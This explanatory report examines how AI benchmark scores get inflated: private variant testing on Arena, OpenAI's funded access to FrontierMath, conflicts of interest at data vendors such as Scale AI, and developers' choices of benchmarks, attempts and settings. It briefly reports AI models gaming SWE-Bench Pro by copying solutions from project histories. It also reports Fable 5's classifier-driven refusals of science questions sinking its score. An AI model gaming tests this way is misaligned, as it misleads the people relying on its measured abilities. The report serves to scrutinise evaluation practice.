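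New votes on the winning model remove the error, but only gradually if the old votes still count. A score that is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes will on average still be about 8 points too high after another 2,000. If Arena discarded the votes from before the release, the overstatement would disappear immediately.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Assuming Arena's usual 95 per cent margins, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Identical models would differ by at least 38 points only about once in 35 comparisons, so visitors probably preferred the higher-scoring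 variant.

### When the variants really differ

Developers rarely test identical copies, so Singh and colleagues also simulated variants of differing quality. They found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, compared with around 100 in an earlier version of the simulation. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical response to the earlier version, that the result depended on how widely the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and that they had not used the Bradley–Terry model. The revised simulation uses that model, but its result still depends on the assumed spread.

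Arena's more important objection is that the simulation mixes luck with real improvement. Suppose that 27 variants get 3,000 votes each and that their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. The winner's measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant's true score. About 38 of those points come from picking a variant that visitors really do prefer. The other 4 come from luck, and only those will disappear when the variant gets fresh votes.

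Arena sees the 38 points as a sign of the benchmark working as intended, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if every developer has the same opportunity to test variants and if visitors prefer better answers. If opportunities differ, a developer that enters one typical variant will rank below an equally capable competitor that picked the best of 27. If length and formatting sway visitors, the competitor will partly be selecting for those. The customised Llama 4 model shows that a developer can pursue votes with traits that many users wouldn't want in the product.

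### Arena's reply

Arena answered the other accusations in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

Arena pointed out that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the leaderboard, not the 8.8 per cent that critics seemed to imply. The lower figure did leave out open-weight models such as Llama. The revised paper lists the two groups separately, and together they receive 38.6 per cent of the data. The correction doesn't affect the finding that Google and OpenAI together received about 40 per cent of the data.

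Arena also disputed the size of the benefit from private testing, estimating it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table above, so the two sides largely agree about the effect of luck. Arena was also right that the scores of the identical Aya models had overlapping margins of error, but a developer could still publish the luckier score, as the critics argued.

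Arena objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, and that the reported 112 per cent gain does not measure any change in scores on Arena itself. The figure is the relative rise in the win rate on ArenaHard. But the objection is slightly overstated, because Arena published ArenaHard, whose results correlate closely with Arena's rankings. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps, but it does not reliably show the size of the benefit.

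Arena denied favouring large developers. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine models since January, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues write that Cohere had never tested a private variant before their own experiments, so its recent total doesn't show that smaller developers generally knew they could. The evidence also doesn't show that Arena turned anyone away. Arena said its sampling was uneven because it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to improve the experience for users.

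Whether the policy was secret is disputed. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had publicly described private "preview testing" with developers in March 2024. But in its reply to the critics, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants, so the right to test many at once had apparently not been spelled out before.

Arena first responded publicly that it published only the score of the model that a developer released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because a developer could still test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest. Willison, a software developer with no model on the leaderboard, asked for a footnote to each top score giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. This would let readers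 make the calculation above themselves.

### What Arena changed

The critics had asked Arena to make five changes: stop allowing scores to be withdrawn, set a public limit on private variants, retire open and proprietary models equally, sample models more fairly, and publish a full list of retired models. Arena has clearly adopted the last, since it now keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles.

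LMArena has also reduced the effect of lucky scores. Under an earlier version of its policy, it marked a score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label, "preliminary", to any model that a developer tested anonymously before release, but doesn't state how many fresh votes are needed to remove it. The earlier policy generally called for 3,000 votes before a model was listed. The minimum is now 1,000, although Arena typically collects more. As the table shows, the best of many scores is more misleading when there are fewer votes.

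The Llama 4 episode led to stricter rules on what a developer can enter. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wanted a score before a model's official release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Developers can still test an unlimited number of variants if Arena has the capacity. They receive the results privately, can withdraw a variant before its test is complete, and don't have to disclose how many they tried. Arena has dealt with much of the statistical error, but developers that test more variants than their competitors still have an advantage.

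### From university project to company

Arena first relied on grants and donations, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. In spring 2025, around the time of the Llama 4 scandal, Arena announced that it was becoming a company. It had by then run more than 300 pre-release tests. In September 2025 it began selling a service called AI Evaluations to businesses and model developers.

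The service grew quickly. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* explains that developers pay by the number of battles, votes and questions they use, while the visitors who vote are unpaid.

Reuters reported in January 2026 that Arena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, about three times its value eight months earlier. The venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office led that round, and Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed also took part. In October, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a further $200 million round at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

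Some of these investors also own shares in companies that Arena ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. Lightspeed's *Arena* lists Ion Stoica as Arena's co-founder and chairman. He also co-founded Databricks, whose model DBRX has appeared on the leaderboard. An investor with shares in both a developer and Arena could gain from a high ranking for the developer, but would lose money if customers stopped trusting Arena.

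### Policy, money and the comparison with Artificial Analysis

The title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* states Arena's conflict of interest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't show whether the money has affected the rankings, because its evidence ends in April 2025, five months before Arena launched its paid service. It does show that Arena's policies gave a few large developers more data and more attempts before Arena had this service to sell. Arena's explanation, that its users want to try the newest and best models, is enough to account for much of this advantage.

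The paid service gives Arena a new reason to keep those policies. Sacra notes that Arena's revenue depends on how actively developers test and release models. A strict limit on private variants could annoy Arena's largest customers, and might reduce what they buy if they treat free and paid tests as substitutes. This motive is only suspected, and Arena allowed many variants before it had customers, which is evidence against money as the original cause.

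Artificial Analysis has a similar conflict, but it has a written rule against selling results. Arena's leaderboard policy has detailed rules on how it tests models but none on payment. Neither organisation's policy stops a ranked developer from becoming a customer.

Outsiders can also check Artificial Analysis's results more easily than Arena's. Artificial Analysis scores models on fixed questions, so another tester can rerun the public ones and notice if a customer's score is too high. Nobody can repeat Arena's votes under the same conditions. Outsiders can check Arena's calculations, because it has published its ranking code and some of its data, but they can't check private tests that a developer chose to leave unpublished. Fixed questions don't prevent selection either, because a developer can test as many variants of a model as it likes on the public ones before choosing which to release.

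To test the suspicion that money affects Arena's rankings, a researcher would need to know when each developer became a customer. The researcher could then check whether customers' models rose on Arena after they started paying, compared with the same models' scores on tests that Arena doesn't run. The researcher would also need to know how many private variants each developer had tested, since a customer might rise simply by testing more of them.

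## Benchmarks whose makers are paid by AI developers

Some AI developers pay for a benchmark or buy training data from the company that wrote the benchmark. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

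The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned all of them. It could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. (A holdout set is test material kept from developers so that a score can't come from having seen it.) Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. This let OpenAI, but not its competitors, run the benchmark in-house as often as it liked.

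Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but the funding became public only on 20 December, when OpenAI announced its model o3. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. That day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems until January 2025, after contributors and outside researchers had raised concerns.

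More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and many of them didn't know that an AI company was funding it. The contract stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public, but Epoch AI concedes that it was free to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

The secrecy also meant that anyone who thought only Epoch AI had the problems would have taken o3's score of 25 per cent as a result on questions OpenAI had never seen. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Even a developer that keeps such a promise can use a benchmark to choose between versions of a model, which raises the published score in the same way as private testing on Arena. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or used them in this way. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told critics that he believed OpenAI's figure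 but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

The economist Paul Romer objected to that plan in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* because OpenAI would own the questions in the holdout set too. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He had a point, because a company that has 50 questions but no solutions can hire mathematicians to solve them. At two days per question, that would take 100 days of paid work, which a large developer could easily afford. The company could also look at the topics and train its model on similar mathematics. Withholding only the solutions makes cheating more laborious and harder to do by accident, but still possible.

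### Two scores for o3

Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model (Crouse 2025, in *OpenAI's o3*). The released model solved about 10 per cent of the problems. If the tests had been equally hard, a 15-point gap would be about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three other possible explanations for the difference between OpenAI's result and Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It may also have let the model compute for longer on each problem. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that o3 scored above 25 per cent with aggressive computing settings, as Dataconomy (2025) reported. Finally, the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's.

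The model had also changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which covers tests of the December version on different puzzles, now carries a note that OpenAI has confirmed the released version is not the same. BusinessGhana quotes ARC Prize as saying that every released version of o3 used less computing power than the version ARC Prize had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

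The extra computing and the change of model probably explain most of the gap, as the different problem sets can't account for all of it. The released model solved about 29 of Epoch AI's 290 problems. Suppose OpenAI's 180 problems all stayed in the full collection of 300, which consists of those 290 and ten that Epoch AI made public. In the most favourable case, OpenAI's 180 would include all 29 solved problems and all ten public ones, and the model could solve those ten too. It would then have scored 39 out of 180, or 22 per cent. A more realistic case would give a much lower figure.

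The two scores show that the figure OpenAI used to promote o3 in December came from a more expensive system than the one customers could buy in April. The gap doesn't suggest that OpenAI cheated. Training on the solutions would explain it poorly, because a model that had memorised answers would need little computing power to repeat them, and a released version with the same training would probably have kept many of them.

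### What the held-out problems show

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned, is research-level. In the version that Epoch AI used until June 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private questions in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. The Tier 4 arrangement was closer to what Romer had asked for.

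In *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI published separate scores for the FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI had and for the rest.

| OpenAI model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

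In Tier 4, GPT-5.2 did much worse on the problems OpenAI could see than on those held out from it, although it should have done better on them if OpenAI's access had helped. Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting, which would have made the model better at these particular problems than at others like them. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed no sign of an advantage either, since five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved at least once were held out (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

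The result for Tiers 1 to 3 is less reassuring. The holdout set has 53 problems, so it can detect only a large effect. The gap is 10 points in the direction that would suggest an advantage, with a standard error of 7.5 points. It could easily be chance, as Epoch AI says, but with that standard error the data are also compatible with a true advantage of 25 points.

The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard, and the Tier 4 scores give some reason to doubt that. Other companies' models provide a check, because their makers have had access to neither group. Suppose a Google model scores 20 per cent on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI can see and 45 per cent on the others. The held-out problems are then probably easier, by about 25 points for a model of that strength. If an OpenAI model of similar strength scored 35 and 45 per cent, the 10-point gap would suggest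 that access raised its score on the problems OpenAI can see by about 15 points. A reliable answer would require several models, because there are so few problems.

### What Epoch AI has changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no non-disclosure agreement and said it would publish the result whatever it was. Grok 4 scored 2 per cent on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Epoch AI reported that technical failures affected eight of the 48 attempts and that it generally counted such failures as wrong answers. In this one case, the developer's payment did not lead to a flattering score.

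The quality of the questions turned out to be a more serious problem. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The following month Epoch AI released a second version, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI also lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work for OpenAI, so OpenAI, which paid for the problems, seems to have helped pay for checking them. The corrected answers apply to every company's models and needn't favour OpenAI's, provided that reviewers also looked for errors in problems that its models had supposedly solved.

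The benchmark has since become nearly saturated. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. By then, at least one model had solved each problem, though no single model had necessarily solved them all in one run.

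Epoch AI's newer mathematics benchmarks rely less on a sponsor's restraint. FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026, consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so a funder has no solutions to leak. Epoch AI owns this benchmark outright but sells any company access to the programs that check proposed solutions. At the launch, only OpenAI had bought access (Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*). A developer with these programs can let a model make thousands of attempts and find out immediately which ones succeed. OpenAI has therefore kept a practical advantage over its competitors, though this time they can buy the same access.

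FrontierMath Erdős goes further, because both its 68 unsolved problems and the code for running it are public. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within a budget of $300 each, while two older OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none. Epoch AI then gave only Astra many more attempts, with larger budgets, and it solved another three. Counting all five solutions would have overstated OpenAI's lead, and Epoch AI left Astra's official score at 3 per cent.

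In October 2026 Epoch AI also began to publish reviews of other organisations' benchmarks (Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*), so it now grades products that compete with its own. The errors in FrontierMath are a reason for it to be modest as a reviewer, though its staff have presumably learned from them what to look for.

### Vendors that sell the remedy

OpenAI commissioned and paid for a mathematics test. A data vendor can instead publish a benchmark at its own expense and earn the money back by selling training data for the same kind of work. It can produce that data using the experts, instructions and answer-checking software it already has from making the benchmark.

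A benchmark maker that sells training data to AI developers has two conflicting interests. Low scores at launch help create demand for its data, but its customers' scores should rise later so that the data appears to work. The vendor also has a reason to test skills that its data can improve, and less reason to test weaknesses that buying more data wouldn't fix, however important they are.

Scale AI is the most prominent example of a benchmark maker paid by AI developers. It helped build Humanity's Last Exam, and in September 2025 it released SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, divided into public, held-out and commercial sets (Tessl). The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

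OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew its support less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories instead of solving the tasks (The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

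The best models' pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to NeuronFeed. If 30 per cent of tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score only 70 per cent, so at least 10 of the 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Tests that accept bad solutions may account for most of those points, since OpenAI's human reviewers found such tests in 9.4 per cent of tasks. Copying could account for others.

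A developer whose model failed the over-strict tasks could have paid for training data to fix a weakness that its model didn't have. That would have benefited data vendors, but it isn't evidence that Scale AI made the tasks faulty on purpose. The Decoder attributes the problems to building the tasks from real software projects, and OpenAI's own SWE-bench Verified had many of the same faults for the same reason. Scale AI's financial interest matters more after the tasks are made, because a company that profits from low scores has less reason to look for errors that keep them low. In this case, a customer of the benchmark looked for them.

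### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 the AI developer Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that tests developers' models and keeps some of its test questions secret. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for non-voting shares and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

Because Meta is Scale AI's largest shareholder, Scale AI might rank Meta's models too highly or give Meta access to the hidden tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. About 1,100 of the benchmark's tasks are outside the public set, and they protect against contamination only if nobody who trains models can see them. Meta's shares give it no vote and no formal right to the tasks, but other developers have to trust Scale AI's staff not to share them with Meta. There is no public evidence that Meta has received any of them.

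Meta's stake in Scale AI did not stop OpenAI, a competitor, from recommending the benchmark eight months after the purchase. Scale AI also has a commercial reason to stay neutral, because developers other than Meta can take their business to another vendor. Anyone with access to both the public and hidden tasks could look for favouritism by checking whether Meta's models do unusually well on the hidden tasks, compared with other models that score about the same on the public ones.

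### Bias without bad faith

A vendor's private evaluation can favour its customers even if no questions leak. Vendors pay experts to write model answers for training, and they may use the same experts, or people with the same instructions, to judge answers in the evaluation. These experts develop shared preferences, perhaps for a short summary at the top or a particular way of setting out a proof. A model trained on their answers learns to write this way, and the experts then give it higher scores for doing so.

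Suppose that two models are equally good, and that model A learned from the vendor's experts while model B did not. In 70 per cent of comparisons one answer is clearly better, and each model wins half of these. In the other 30 per cent the answers are equally good, so style decides, and the experts choose their own style 80 per cent of the time. Model A then wins

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59,

or 59 per cent of all comparisons. On Arena's scale that is a lead of 63 points, which is almost five times the average boost that a developer gets by luck from publishing the best of 27 equally good variants. None of the experts has done anything dishonest.

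Models also gain an advantage from training on tasks that resemble the test. A vendor that sells 10,000 exercises in contract law and then publishes a private benchmark in contract law will probably write both in much the same way, even if no question appears in both. Its customers' models will then have trained on the benchmark's format. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this affects scores, because they can't see the exercises or the test.

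The problem is worst where people judge the quality of an answer and much smaller where a program checks the result, as in SWE-Bench Pro, though the choice of tasks can still favour customers. A vendor can reduce the problem by using separate groups of experts for training and testing, and by having outsiders judge a sample of the answers again. If the outsiders preferred model A in only 50 per cent of the comparisons above, the nine-point difference would measure the effect of the house style.

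Vendors can reply that they have the experts and the money. Hard questions in medicine, law or physics have to come from people who could earn a good fee elsewhere. A data vendor knows where to find them and can spread the cost over several products, whereas a university group would have to start from nothing with each grant. Epoch AI's search for funding supports this argument, because it approached several possible funders before partnering with OpenAI. Private tests also protect against contamination, which has damaged many public ones.

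Other funding has become available since then. Epoch AI lists a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath, and support from Schmidt Sciences for the pilot of Open Problems. METR hired Epoch AI in 2025 to build a software engineering benchmark. These examples weaken the claim that only the industry will pay for difficult tests, but they don't show that donors would pay for tests in every field where vendors now write them.

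### What a holdout set can and cannot repair

Epoch AI and Scale AI both present held-out questions as a safeguard against their customers' advantages. Holding out questions guards against contamination, but not against the influence of a vendor's choice of subject or its experts' preferences.

A benchmark's questions can also be hard to keep secret. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. Epoch AI avoided this with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 by running it through another company, Fireworks, for data security. That was possible because anyone can download the model. Evaluators who test closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep or study what they send.

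Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from correcting them. FutureHouse published its audit of Humanity's Last Exam within months of the exam's release. FrontierMath's private problems were in use for about a year and a half before Epoch AI's review found how many were faulty.

Hidden questions can even make a benchmark less informative if they test a different mixture of skills from the public ones. Dave and colleagues explored this in their simulated market. They describe each imaginary model by its strength in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each of 13 benchmarks by the weight it gives to each area. A model's expected score is the sum of its strengths multiplied by the weights. If *c* is a model's strength in an area, *p* the weight of that area in the public questions and *h* its weight in the hidden ones, then switching to hidden questions changes the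 score by

Σ *c*(*h* − *p*),

where the sum runs over all six areas. The score rises if the hidden questions put more weight on what the model is already good at.

A medical benchmark might have public questions that are 65 per cent knowledge and 35 per cent reasoning, and hidden questions that are 45 per cent knowledge and 55 per cent reasoning. A model that scores 50 per cent on knowledge and 70 per cent on reasoning would score 57 per cent on the public questions and 61 per cent on the hidden ones, although it would be no more useful to a doctor. If the public score was already higher than doctors' satisfaction with the model justified, hiding the questions would make the benchmark more misleading.

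In the simulation, language models played the providers and decided where to invest. Moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks shrank the gap between score and user satisfaction on ten of the 13 benchmarks. In all ten runs, it widened the gap on the other three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. When fixed rules replaced the language models, the gap shrank on nine. When the researchers gave the hidden questions exactly the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. This suggests that the mixture of skills caused the widening, and that benchmark makers should choose hidden questions at random from the same pool as the public ones.

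These results depend on the set-up. The researchers made up the weights, including the direction in which the hidden questions differed, and calculated satisfaction with a formula that nobody has checked against real users. When they included a test of specialist knowledge among the first benchmarks, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. When they counted only the users who care most about safety, the gaps for four of the 13 benchmarks switched between shrinking and widening.

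Epoch AI could test the idea on FrontierMath, since it has run many companies' models on both the held-out problems and the rest. If models that are strong in a field such as number theory consistently scored higher on the held-out problems than on the rest, while other models scored lower, the two sets of problems would contain different mixtures of mathematics.

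## What developers choose to test and report about their own models

Developers themselves run about 68 per cent of the evaluations in their system cards. A developer that tests its own model decides which benchmarks to show, which competitors to include, which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and how long it can compute. Each of these decisions can raise a published score without anybody reporting a false number.

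### Which benchmarks appear in a launch chart

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 appeared in only one company's announcements. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. The choice of coding benchmarks varies similarly. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 26 public coding benchmarks in 39 releases by six developers over the year to October 2026. Customers comparing two models will therefore often find that the developers reported different tests.

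Choosing which results to publish can make a developer's model look better than an equally good competitor. Suppose a developer compares the two models on 12 benchmarks, and each model is equally likely to lead on each one. There is a 61 per cent chance that the developer's model will lead on at least six. If it does, the developer can publish a chart of six benchmarks with its model ahead on all of them. All six scores would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell that the models were equal without seeing the other six.

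Developers may leave out a benchmark for reasons other than a bad result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, which are both saturated, meaning that the best models already score near the maximum. It adds that developers may also omit a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons. An outsider can sometimes find out which reason applies by running the missing test. If the model does about as well as its competitors, saturation is the more likely reason.

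Developers also choose which skill to say a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. Published criticism of a benchmark seems to have little effect on its use. More than 60 per cent of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse had reported that many of its chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

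### Competitors, tools and attempts

Developers can run competitors' models themselves or copy competitors' published scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In eight, the developers had rerun all the models under one set-up, while in 22 they had copied some or all of the competitors' scores. A difference between a developer's own score and a copied one may come from the set-up rather than the models. Copying isn't necessarily unfair to competitors, though, since they presumably published the best scores they could get.

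When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported existing scores for competitors' models. It generally ran its own model at maximum effort and averaged five trials, according to Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of the system card. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, came from a run with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool (R&D World, 2026), so it partly measures the tool.

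The number of attempts allowed at each task can affect a score more than any of this. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easier and half are harder, and a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving each easier task and a 10 per cent chance of solving each harder one. With one attempt at each task, it will score 35 per cent on average. With five attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 99 per cent on each easier task and 41 per cent on each harder one, so a developer that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds would report 70 per cent. That figure is useful to a customer who can check answers automatically and keep one that works, but a customer who will use the first answer needs the 35 per cent figure.

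A developer can also repeat the whole test and publish the best run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of a single configuration on a benchmark of 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points, partly because the AI judge used different criteria in different runs. With that much variation, the best of five runs would be about 6 points above the mean on average. Averaging the five runs would reduce the standard deviation of the published score to 2.4 points.

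Extra computing time usually raises scores too, so a score is easier to interpret if the developer states how long the model took. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. In its simulations, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes, so the improvement didn't come from giving the new model more time.

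### One launch, several defensible scores

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, and they have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that screen prompts for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a prompt, either Fable 5 refuses it or an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

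On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported 88.0 per cent for Mythos 5 and 84.3 per cent for Fable 5. In 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's trials, a safety refusal caused a switch to Opus 4.8 partway through. If the remaining trials went as well as they did for Mythos 5, the switch lowered the success rate in the affected trials by about 18 points. A stricter tester could count the affected trials as failures, because Fable 5 didn't finish them. Fable 5 would then score at most 79.1 per cent.

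| Model and scoring on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with help from Opus 4.8 | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5, with Codex CLI | 83.4% |
| Fable 5, switched trials counted as failures | at most 79.1% |

The 88.0 per cent figure is the relevant one for someone worried about what the weights could do without the safeguards. Most customers would get something closer to 84.3 per cent. The lowest figure measures what Fable 5 can finish alone, and it puts Fable 5 behind GPT-5.5 instead of ahead. Readers can work out this last figure only because Anthropic published the share of switched trials.

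Scores can differ far more in subjects that the classifiers block. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused were included, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56 per cent and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38 per cent of the questions, so Fable 5 refused at least that many and was right on at least 89 per cent of those it answered. Its lower score was due much more to refusals than to wrong answers.

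Independent testers don't always agree with each other either. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 85.02 per cent, or 79.03 per cent if tasks on which older models helped are counted as failures. Artificial Analysis (2026), also with older models helping, measured 91.4 per cent on the same benchmark, about six points above Vals AI's higher figure. A six-point gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is therefore not enough to show that the developer inflated its score.

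### Whether outsiders get the same scores

Outsiders can repeat a test properly only if they know the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the records lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. The database had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. Some of these gaps may be a fault of the database, because the collection software could have missed settings that a developer gave in a footnote.

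The researchers also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5 per cent. The analysis doesn't account for chance or show whether the developers' scores were usually higher.

Epoch AI checked for inflated scores by comparing published GPQA Diamond results for eight developers' models with its own runs. None of the differences was statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven developers' scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 1.0, which is compatible with anything from no inflation to an average of about 3 points. This is good evidence against large, widespread inflation on this benchmark. But GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, and developers have more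 room to choose favourable tools and settings on tests where a model writes software or uses a computer.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Mai and Liang that outside testers often got substantially lower scores than developers, who frequently used nonstandard prompts. Epoch AI's score for o3 on FrontierMath was far below the one OpenAI had announced, but Epoch tested the released model, which differed from the one OpenAI had tested and probably had less computing time.

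Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case of a developer choosing test settings to make its model look good. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results were "fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks (*The Benchmark Trap* (2026)). Epoch AI's comparison would not have revealed this, because its score for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points below Meta's, the largest shortfall among the eight but within the margin of error. If a developer uses a different variant for each benchmark, each score it reports can be accurate even though no single model could achieve them all.

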